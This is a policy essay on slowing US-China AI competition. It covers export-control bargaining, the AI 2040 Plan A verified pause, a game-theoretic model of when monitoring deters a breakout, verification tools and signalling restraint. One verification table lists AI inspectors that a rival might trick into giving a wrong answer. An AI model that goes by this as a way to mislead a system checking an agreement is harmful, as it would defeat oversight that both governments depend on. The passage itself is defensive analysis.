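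GRIT's first few unconditional steps suit the beginning of such an exchange, when neither side trusts the other and a missing reply may only mean that the offer went unnoticed. After that, a generous form of tit-for-tat would be safer. Washington could ask for an explanation after one ambiguous breach, and shorten its own restraint only if the breaches continued or the first was unmistakable. Officials could not directly apply the figure of forgiving one defection in three, because it comes from invented payoffs and a game with no foreseeable end, and the safe amount is lower in a shorter game. Washington should not forgive the theft of a model's weights, because the thief would keep the benefit however firmly Washington responded.

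*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies players who take turns, as two governments would if they answered each other's pauses. It finds that forgiveness can sustain cooperation despite errors, but that opponents can exploit it if cooperation is not valuable enough. Washington would therefore need some evidence that Beijing valued the exchange. It would be good evidence if China observed a catch-up period for one of its own models, but the United States might not want to wait for China to take the lead first. It could instead ask China for a smaller sacrifice now, such as ending attacks on civilian infrastructure while American defenders used the catch-up period to repair their software.

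## Using export controls to bargain for a slowdown

If both countries slow down while the United States is ahead, China stays behind for as long as the slowdown lasts, which gives Beijing an obvious reason to refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that Washington should bring China to a mutual deal by threatening to throttle its AI industry, which means holding the industry back by restricting its access to advanced chips.

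The United States would also offer to lift these same restrictions, giving up its policy of limiting Chinese AI through chips if China agreed to slow down. In a passage reprinted in Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, Goldstein and Salib concede that Chinese systems could then catch up quickly and might even take the lead. They still think a deal would probably require accepting parity, because neither country seems willing to let the other pull far ahead.

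Amodei would use export controls to lengthen the American lead, then use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously, whether or not China agreed to anything. Goldstein and Salib would give up the lead in exchange for China's agreement to a slowdown. Their proposal is an unusual hedge because the United States would keep its advantage only until China accepted the offer.

### Who moves first

If Washington lifted its controls at once, China could fill its data centres with American chips and go on racing. If China slowed down first, it would fall further behind with no guarantee of getting the chips. The following order would divide the risk between them:

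1. Washington states which limits both countries would observe, which chips it would release, and which further controls it would impose after a deadline.
2. While the two governments negotiate, neither adds new trade restrictions.
3. If they agree, both slow down on the same date. Washington releases chips in batches, each one after checks confirm that China is keeping to the limits.
4. If the talks fail or China breaks the limits, Washington stops the releases and tightens its controls.

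| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | Gains time for safety, loses its lead | Gains chips and a route to parity, develops frontier AI more slowly |
| China refuses | Keeps or extends its lead, continues to race | Stays free to race, with fewer chips |
| China slows down, Washington keeps the controls | Keeps its lead over a slower rival | Remains in second place |
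| Washington lifts the controls, China keeps racing | Loses its lead and gets no lasting slowdown | Gains chips and a chance to overtake |

China's answer depends partly on whether it expects Washington to lift the controls. As an invented example, suppose China assigns a value of 7 to a completed deal, 3 to racing under tightened controls, and 1 to slowing down while the controls stay in place. If China thinks Washington will lift the controls with probability *b*, accepting is worth 7*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 6*b*. China does better by accepting if *b* is above 1/3. If Chinese chips improve until racing under controls is worth 5, *b* has to be above 2/3.

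Tightening the controls makes refusal less attractive, but it can also make the promise harder to believe. Suppose tighter controls reduce the value of racing from 3 to 2, so that China accepts the deal if *b* exceeds 1/6. If they also reduce *b* from 0.4 to 0.1, China will refuse a deal it would have accepted before.

### Would China settle for parity?

Some Chinese objections to pacing fit Goldstein and Salib's premise. In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, from the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's progress is the problem. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, warns that talk of arms control could entrench existing technological disparities, but it endorses reciprocal constraints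 in principle. An offer of parity would answer this objection better than Amodei's plan does.

But Beijing may expect to do better than parity. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, and that a slowdown would impose a ceiling just as this advantage became clearer. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of its nearest Chinese rival in March 2026. If Chinese leaders think they will soon catch up anyway, an offer to let them catch up gives them little reason to agree, and the deal depends mostly on the threat.

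### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes using access to chips mainly as an incentive to join an international agreement. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and stopping non-members from acquiring dangerous systems. The benefits might include cash, subsidised use of advanced models, or computing capacity to run them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

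The United States and its allies could enforce this because, according to O'Keefe, they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. He would keep export controls but exempt countries for as long as they remained members, so Washington could use its leverage without giving it up. Belfield's similar proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), also makes access to advanced chips a key incentive for taking part. Goldstein and Salib's deal could work similarly if Washington suspended its controls for a year at a time instead of repealing them.

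O'Keefe asks for less than they do, because common safety standards would not necessarily slow AI development. He also leaves open whether China could join. He warns that if China built an independent chip industry, the agreement would be seriously weaker without China as a member. This is an argument for inviting China early, while it still needs foreign chips.

O'Keefe also warns that a country could keep shared chips or model weights after leaving the agreement, a risk that applies to both proposals. Offering internet access to a finished model is safer because the provider can withdraw it, but that access would be much less useful to a country that wants to build its own.

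### Leverage or a lasting barrier

Export controls are useful in a bargain only if the government that imposed them is willing to lift them, and many supporters of American controls want to keep them. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" of the Biden years as an effort to stay several generations ahead in chips and AI. Anthropic also wants controls to secure a commanding lead. Officials with this aim would see lifting the controls as a defeat even if China kept its side of the deal.

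Congress could make the controls harder to bargain away. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in January 2026, would require the government to deny licences for any chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200, and would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block other sales of advanced chips (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). A law like this would make the threat more credible, because a president could not quietly drop it. It would also prevent the president from promising China the best chips.

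President Trump has been more willing to sell chips, but on terms that would keep China behind. In November 2026, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* from the Singapore news channel CNA, he suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends that Washington do this more systematically, by pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own and preserving a fixed advantage in computing power. This might be a sensible sales policy, but if Goldstein and Salib are right about China, it would not secure a slowdown, because it would keep China in second place.

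The United States has bargained with an export control before. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) reports that in October 2025 it suspended a rule against exports to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and in exchange China paused its new restrictions on rare earths. Neither government accepted limits on its AI. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that AI capability cannot be traded the way tariffs and rare earths can, because both governments think it determines their relative power.

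The United States has also loosened some controls without asking for restraint. When Trump agreed to sell H200 chips to China in December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that he was getting little in return. Washington cannot offer China the same concession again in exchange for a slowdown.

### How quickly can China find substitutes?

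William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft, thinks economic pressure works only under three conditions. The country applying it must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same goods elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand must be modest enough for the target to accept. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), applies these conditions to American policy.

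The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies turned to suppliers in Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Advanced chips are much harder to replace. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites an estimate that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, with a combined computing capacity less than 1 percent of what its American competitors produced. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, says China's best chips are falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls.

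Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between models at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six or seven. Both estimates suggest that a chip shortage holds China back less than the hardware figures imply. Part of the reason is that Chinese developers quickly copy US advances, so a threat to tighten export controls would be stronger if Washington could also stop the copying.

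There is some early evidence that tighter controls can slow Chinese AI progress. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, relays a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation had done so within weeks. This evidence is second-hand and covers only a few weeks, so it gives little indication of how long the effect will last.

Over several years, controls also encourage the target to develop substitutes. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* credits the Biden-era controls with greatly accelerating China's drive for self-reliance, and The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concludes that they bought time but also produced a parallel Chinese industry. Abiri cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Western controls had much effect on Soviet technological development during the Cold War. The Cold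 War comparison is imperfect because modern chipmaking depends on a few suppliers that Washington and its allies can restrict.

Beijing has already passed up some American chips. By May 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had shipped. The Chinese government told companies to pause their orders and steered them towards domestic chips. It has asked instead for looser controls and for relief on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI chips. These concessions would be worth more to Beijing than H200s, but they would also help China replace American chips, leaving Washington with less leverage if the deal broke down.

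### China's counter-threat

According to China Focus, China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, which it can withhold in response to export controls. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says that China retaliated effectively in the 2025 trade war and that Trump backed down. The truce that followed runs until 10 January 2027, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to respond to further American restrictions with its own. If Washington threatened to slow Chinese AI, it would have to be prepared for shortages in American factories.

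The United States could try to reduce this vulnerability first. Asdal, Koch and Tan propose rebuilding American rare-earth supply with a security that converts into ownership if Beijing uses its exports as a weapon, according to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Proposed Canada Projection Operation*. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and China would be improving its chips in the meantime.

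Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would keep AI safety out of such bargaining altogether. "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips," she writes. She notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A deal tied to chip controls would strengthen that suspicion and could collapse in a later trade dispute.

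Separate talks would be less exposed to trade disputes, but they would give Beijing little reason to accept a slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favours narrow talks alongside maximum pressure. It predicts that China will be far less willing to limit its AI development than it was in 2024 to agree to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Such talks might produce a channel for reporting incidents, but probably not a slowdown.

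### If China refuses

If Washington carried out its threat and China still refused, American companies would lose sales. Esposito and Sergi report that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. That is an upper limit on the loss, since Beijing already discourages some purchases. Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that new restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. China might also withhold rare earths, and its companies would have more reason to buy from Huawei.

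The United States might still get a longer lead, which it could use to slow down its own development. If tighter controls extended the lead from seven months to ten, American companies could work at half speed for 20 months instead of 14 before China caught up. But Washington could tighten its controls without issuing an ultimatum. Once it had made the threat, it would have to choose between accepting these drawbacks and showing China that it had been bluffing.

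### If China breaks the deal

The United States could lose more if it lifted the controls and China then cheated. If China quadrupled its computing power under the deal, the American lead would shrink as much as if American companies had cut their own to a quarter. The lead might disappear or fall to a little over three months, based on the Institute for Progress's figures.

An increase of this size would probably take several large shipments. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, warned in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* that the H200 sales alone would triple the computing power China added in the following year. Chips that China had already bought would remain useful for some time. According to AI Frontiers, many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, although Nvidia has a newer generation.

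Releasing chips in batches would limit the damage if China broke the deal. If China had only doubled its computing power by then, the American lead would still be about three to five months. If American companies had also spent three months at half speed before Washington noticed, the lead would be roughly two to four months.

Washington could limit its losses further by renting computing power to China instead of selling it chips. GZERO Media reports that in November 2026 Washington moved to restrict Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. It could offer to allow such use again in return for a slowdown, and the data centres could cut off Chinese customers if Beijing broke the deal. But China's AI companies would then depend on American permission, and Beijing might not regard that as parity.

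## A verified pause: AI 2040's Plan A and how long it could hold

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow down together and China gets parity as part of the deal. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors' term for this, a "verified slowdown". Most of Plan A's detail is about how each country would check on the other.

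### The terms of Plan A

The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. They let AI improve under a shared ceiling until 2035, when the best systems match top human experts, and then pause for five years. Researchers spend the pause using those systems to work out how to align more capable ones, and development restarts in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two countries would get control of the chips:

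1. They take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced ones, so the governments order those companies to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to make sure.
2. They trace existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others. The scenario's authors expect to find 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other's chips are doing.

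Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models in these data centres. The two governments would raise the ceiling on capabilities at the same time and at the same rate. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, though their customers' conversations would stay private. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), reporting an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than ten billion dollars. The hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

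As a worst case, AI 2040 assumes that China hides the 1.5 percent of chips that nobody finds and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. AI 2040 calculates that such a project would have so little computing power that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But the agreement runs for 11 years before development restarts, so the margin could be thin if inspectors never found the chips.

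The estimate also depends on how much a covert project could learn from published research. Open research makes unsafe work easier to spot, but a covert project can read the same papers. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader worried that newly published techniques could make existing open models dangerously capable. Plan A is meant to limit this risk by slowing the search for better methods and getting most of its progress from additional chips. Its authors had hoped that companies would do less research into better methods if they had to publish the results. One of them, Romeo Dean, has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

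Another reader doubted that regulators could manage it. He imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to decide whether an Indian company had published enough about a technique that made its model subtly smarter. By the time the agency had an answer, several other companies would have copied the technique. He preferred controls on physical objects such as chips and chip factories, because governments have more practice with those.

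### Would China sign in order to slow America down?

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for China to accept the pause. Its leaders may share American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would benefit it. An American sceptic could object that China might sign mainly for the second reason, planning to slow the United States down, catch up using published American research, and then leave.

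While the agreement holds, China's motive matters less than its conduct. If inspectors can confirm that Chinese companies are keeping to the ceiling, the United States gets its slowdown whether Beijing fears AI or merely wants to catch up. The motive becomes important if China can leave in a stronger position than when it joined, and Plan A would allow that because other countries and companies would reach the frontier. Kokotajlo considers this an advantage, since he does not want a few companies or governments to control the most powerful systems, but it would leave the United States without a lead if China left.

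Kokotajlo is more worried about the speed of a resumed race. He told Rodriguez and Cox that computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so a later race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much. If the deal collapsed, he would have the two countries destroy the data centres built since it was made. One version puts new data centres in places such as Mongolia, where the other side could bomb them. Destroying them might return both countries to roughly the hardware they had in 2029, but Chinese developers would still know what they had read.

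The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo also cites a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which brings him closer to Amodei on the order of steps.

The deal would also have to hold despite the temptation to cheat. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that, however low the agreed limit on AI capability, each country could gain power by secretly exceeding it. Another replied that countries sometimes honour commitments even when doing so hurts them. A government could rely on the other country to do that, or it could pay for enough inspection to make cheating unattractive.

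### How a follower catches up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when that inspection would be worthwhile. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower progresses through its own research and fast following, which Gan calls diffusion. Fast following closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower catches up.

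In the simplest version, the follower's monthly progress is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that fast following closes. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months,

where *u* is the ratio of fast following to own research when the leader stops.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from fast following. At that rate it would cover 100 points in six months, so it counts as six months behind. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month. It closes 69 points in the first six months and needs another six to close the remaining 31. A leader six months ahead can therefore stop for 12 months before the follower catches up.

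Gan's full model lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI improves, but it keeps the same 12-month catch-up. He took that figure and the six-month lead from earlier work by Plan A's forecasters, then calculated that both would hold if fast following accounted for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. He derived that percentage from the model, not from measurements of Chinese AI.

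### The response window

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. The danger is that the follower breaks out while the leader waits. In the model, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the start of the pause, this window is 12 months if the leader can restart immediately.

The window then shrinks, even if both countries keep the agreement. They stop improving their AI but go on installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns in his model, so four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. After a year of pausing, a follower that broke out would start from the same capability as before but do its own research twice as fast, which cuts the window to 8.6 months. After two years, it would do research four times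 as fast, and the window would be 5.7 months.

An inspection system that was fast enough at the start of the pause can therefore become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breakout, the leader can still respond in time to one that begins in the first weeks. If the breakout begins a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors discovered it.

### When monitoring is worth its price

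Gan gives each outcome a value, the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing, which is worth 1.0. A country that breaks out therefore gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, compared with 2.5 for complying. Breaking out stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

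Inspectors can achieve this with a 12-month window even if they take 31 months on average to discover a breakout. A shorter window requires faster detection, and so more intensive and expensive monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. The table shows, in the same units, what each country's share of the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost.

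| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Until then, the two countries could keep the agreement voluntarily. They might still fail to, because racing remains a stable outcome in the model if each expects the other to race.

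That date moves a good deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

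Shared safety research makes the pause itself safer. In this example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe if the agreement holds from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. The figure of 31.8 months has a different meaning from the others. By then only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. Monitoring is still affordable at that point.

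These calculations assume that a country cheats only if it would gain on average by doing so. When monitoring is just strong enough to deter that country, a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government worried that it had misjudged its rival's motives might insist on no more than 10 percent. By the same formula, that would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, at a cost of more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

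### Copying, catching up and parity

Most of the follower's progress comes from fast following, so reducing it gives the leader more time. If the United States halved the rate at which China learned from its work, and nothing else changed, the catch-up time in Gan's model would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting China's own research speed by a quarter would instead raise it to 13.5 months.

The result reverses if the follower makes up the loss with its own research. Suppose China remains six months behind and moves as fast as before, but gets only 41 percent of its progress from fast following. Its catch-up time falls to 7.6 months because its own research does not slow as it draws closer. Cooperation is then supportable for only 2.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to start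 at the assumed cost of monitoring.

Washington therefore has to watch how China responds to a crackdown on distillation. A pause becomes easier to police if Chinese companies fall behind, but harder if they build up enough computing power and expertise to keep pace without distillation. In the second case, the measured gap between the two countries' models might look the same as before.

Two countries with equally capable AI have no such gap to protect them, since either would be ahead from the first day of a breakout, no matter how good the monitoring was. An agreement between them works only if a small lead isn't worth much, so Gan asks how large a lead a cheat would need for a decisive advantage. Cooperation is supportable for 12.4 months if that lead is the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but it is never supportable if six months is enough.

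This is a serious problem for Plan A, which would bring China level before a five-year pause. If 12 months of progress were decisive, Gan's formula implies that monitoring could cost at most about 8 percent of the assumed price for the pause to last its full term. If computing power doubled once a year instead of twice, that limit would rise to about 35 percent. An agreement that limited new chips, as well as how companies used them, would therefore make the inspectors' job easier.

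Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again, which would make the collapse of a deal less frightening. Someone conceded in reply that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more in a world that had given up its other chips.

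### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides some of the values he gives to survival and control. His example also pauses AI earlier than Plan A does, at a point when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research but cannot yet match the best human scientists. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long Plan A would last. His finding that the response window shrinks while computing power grows is more robust, because it holds across the cases he tries.

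The model's other assumptions matter as much as the price of monitoring. It assumes the leader has lost once the follower's AI passes the leader's paused systems. But in the same example, even if the follower broke out of the pause on the first day and the leader didn't respond for three years, the leader would then restart and still reach expert-level AI first. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm, for instance through a cyberattack.

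The model also depends on the leader's threat to resume racing if it discovers a breakout, which governments might not carry out. The values in the example imply a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both race, but Gan's simulation of the race gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the risk of racing enough to make the threat credible. On those figures, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

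In the simulation, two years of mutual restraint with safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to about 7 percent if the pause holds. But this assumes that the first country to complete the transition safely also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country continues its own development, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79 percent.

### What inspectors might see

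The price of monitoring in this model covers resources such as equipment and staff. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare for a different reason: an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also expose what the state needs to keep secret for its security. A government might therefore refuse an agreement that it could afford and intended to keep. Gan mentions this problem but leaves it out of his calculations.

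AI data centres seem particularly exposed to this problem. The chips that train a civilian model can also run military software, and an inspector who can confirm what the chips are doing may learn about both. The United States was reluctant to admit Soviet inspectors to missile plants in 1987, even though they were only looking for missiles. Inspectors in an AI data centre might come across model weights, research methods and security flaws.

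By the model's rough estimate, if the risk of exposure made each unit of monitoring about 74 percent more costly to either country, the agreement would fail on the first day, before any window had shrunk. Nobody has measured the real increase, which probably differs between the two countries. China has less advanced AI to lose to spies, but its government may be more reluctant to have foreign officials inside its companies.

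The Institute for Progress (IFP) has found the same conflict in data centre equipment. Making a data centre fully verifiable makes it harder to fully secure, because some verification devices give attackers another way in. IFP therefore recommends separate pilot projects, one for a data centre that outsiders can verify and another for one that can protect model weights and other likely targets of theft.

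Engineers are trying to design tools that answer an inspector's question and reveal nothing else. IFP describes four:

| Method | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre meters | Devices record power use and similar signals to tell whether chips are training a model or running one | Operators might disguise the work or tamper with the devices |
| Checks built into chips | A chip securely reports facts about the code it is running | Current versions are limited |
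| Spot checks | A computer repeats a small part of the declared work and compares the results | They cover only work that someone has declared |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads confidential records, reports whether the agreement was kept, and then has its memory wiped | The other side might trick it into giving the wrong answer |

All four apply to data centres that inspectors already know about. Governments would still need satellites, chip sales records and spies to find hidden ones.

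### Preparing to verify while competing

IFP wants Washington to build the tools for a future agreement without pausing now or competing any less hard. It also wants Washington to set thresholds at which companies would move people and chips from the most dangerous automated research to safety work or serving more customers. This kind of hedge sacrifices the least, since it costs money but does not reduce the US lead.

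A good deal of work remains. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. IFP gives no date, but says that most of the promising methods are not yet working prototypes and that barely 50 people in the world work on them. The tools that governments could use today are mostly crude ones:

- **Ready now.** Intelligence agencies can look for large data centres from satellites and follow chip shipments. Governments can send inspectors in large numbers or shut data centres down. Power readings also seem to distinguish training from ordinary use, as long as nobody is trying to hide the difference.
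- **Not ready.** Nobody has a tested system that can withstand a determined government. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output exist, but they slow the computers down too much for the largest systems.
- **Perhaps never possible.** An agreement might allow a type of training only when its purpose was to make AI safer. IFP warns that inspectors may be unable to verify this even in principle.

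If the two countries wanted a deal next year, they would therefore probably have to choose between very intrusive inspections and a simple rule, such as turning machines off. Better tools would let them restrict dangerous research and leave the rest of the industry alone.

IFP proposes developing them through a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. The consortium would lend researchers expensive hardware, fund prizes and build a trial data centre. In one contest, teams would agree to simulated limits on their computers, then win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. Intelligence agencies would improve their ways of locating foreign computing power, in case a deal became urgent before the equipment was ready.

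Washington could share some of this work with Beijing. IFP recommends using the AI dialogue announced in September 2026 to draft common guidelines for automated AI research. The two governments would also discuss which verification tools they might accept, and whether to inspect each other directly or use a third party. Countries with national AI institutes would work on the same questions. American and Chinese companies both rent computers abroad, so an agreement that ignored those computers would leave a large gap.

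The two sides could sensibly begin by exchanging information that both can safely reveal, such as the locations of their largest data centres and the number of chips in each. IFP also wants chips to carry location checks and the American government to keep a register of sales. It proposes these measures partly to stop smuggling into China, but they would also make the first declarations easier to confirm. The same records would be useful for a stricter agreement than Plan A, such as one that capped the computing power used in any training run.

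Beijing would need to trust the tools as well. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement could make other governments less confident in them, but decides that speed matters more. That may be right for a system that checks American companies, but it is risky for an agreement with China. Chinese officials might suspect that an American device in a Chinese data centre was there to spy. They would have reason to, because IFP urges American intelligence agencies in the same report to collect more from Chinese AI executives, researchers and computer systems.

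It also urges Washington to tighten chip controls and curb distillation, arguing that this could extend the American lead to more than two years. In Gan's model, these measures have two opposite effects on a later pause. Restricting China's research and copying lengthens the response window, so monitoring can be less intensive. But a longer lead may convince both governments that the United States would come out ahead in a race. China would then expect a smaller share of power even if it kept the agreement, and would have more to gain from a breakout. If the American share of control after a race rises from 50 to 60 percent and the window stays the same, cooperation can be sustained for 2.9 months instead of 18.9. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger, because it treats the length of the lead and the division of power as separate inputs.

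## Whether the stronger side's promises can be believed

A longer American lead also makes American promises harder for China to trust, because a much stronger United States could break them with few consequences. Patell and Guest (2026) study an extreme version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. By powerful AI they mean roughly what others call AGI or superintelligence.

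The proposed restraint covers only how the United States would use AI, so it could keep developing the technology at full speed. Washington would make the promise for its own benefit, to reduce the risk of a preventive war, in which a rival attacks early because it expects to be helpless later. A hedged strategy involves different promises, such as slowing AI development or lifting export controls if China accepts limits, but China would still rely on a stronger country to keep its word.

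Patell and Guest are unsure whether AI could give any country a decisive advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Such a country would have to be safe from disastrous retaliation, which is hard when its rivals have nuclear weapons. Still, a rival could attack because it feared a decisive advantage, even if one was never technically possible. The fact that private companies build the leading American systems might not reassure the rival, either. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

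### Two reasons for doubt

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle the power-shift problem. A rival can learn little about how a dominant America would behave by watching one that still has to worry about other countries' reactions. Penalties may also become less effective, because forfeiting $100 billion would matter a great deal to the United States today but much less if AI had made its economy many times larger.

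The second obstacle is the type-shift problem. Game theorists call a state's hidden preferences its type and usually assume it stays the same. But an election can replace the leaders who made a promise, and leaders who meant it may change their minds once they are able to dominate other countries. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival has no record to go by and may assume the worst.

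Libya's experience shows why a government might doubt a stronger state's promises. Before dismantling his early nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. Eight years later, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his government. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes this as arguably a broken assurance. The paper also discusses Otto von Bismarck, who defeated Austria and France and then reassured Germany's neighbours by taking no Austrian territory and signing a series of treaties. His policy of restraint delayed an alliance between France and Russia for decades, but his successors undermined that policy.

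### Paying to be believed

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to when the country incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Patell and Guest apply them to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the country pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, and would lose face by doing so |
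| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for research on making AI models obey a published rule to respect sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The government commits itself to funding that research for years |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the value by keeping its promise | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, and forfeits them if it attacks |

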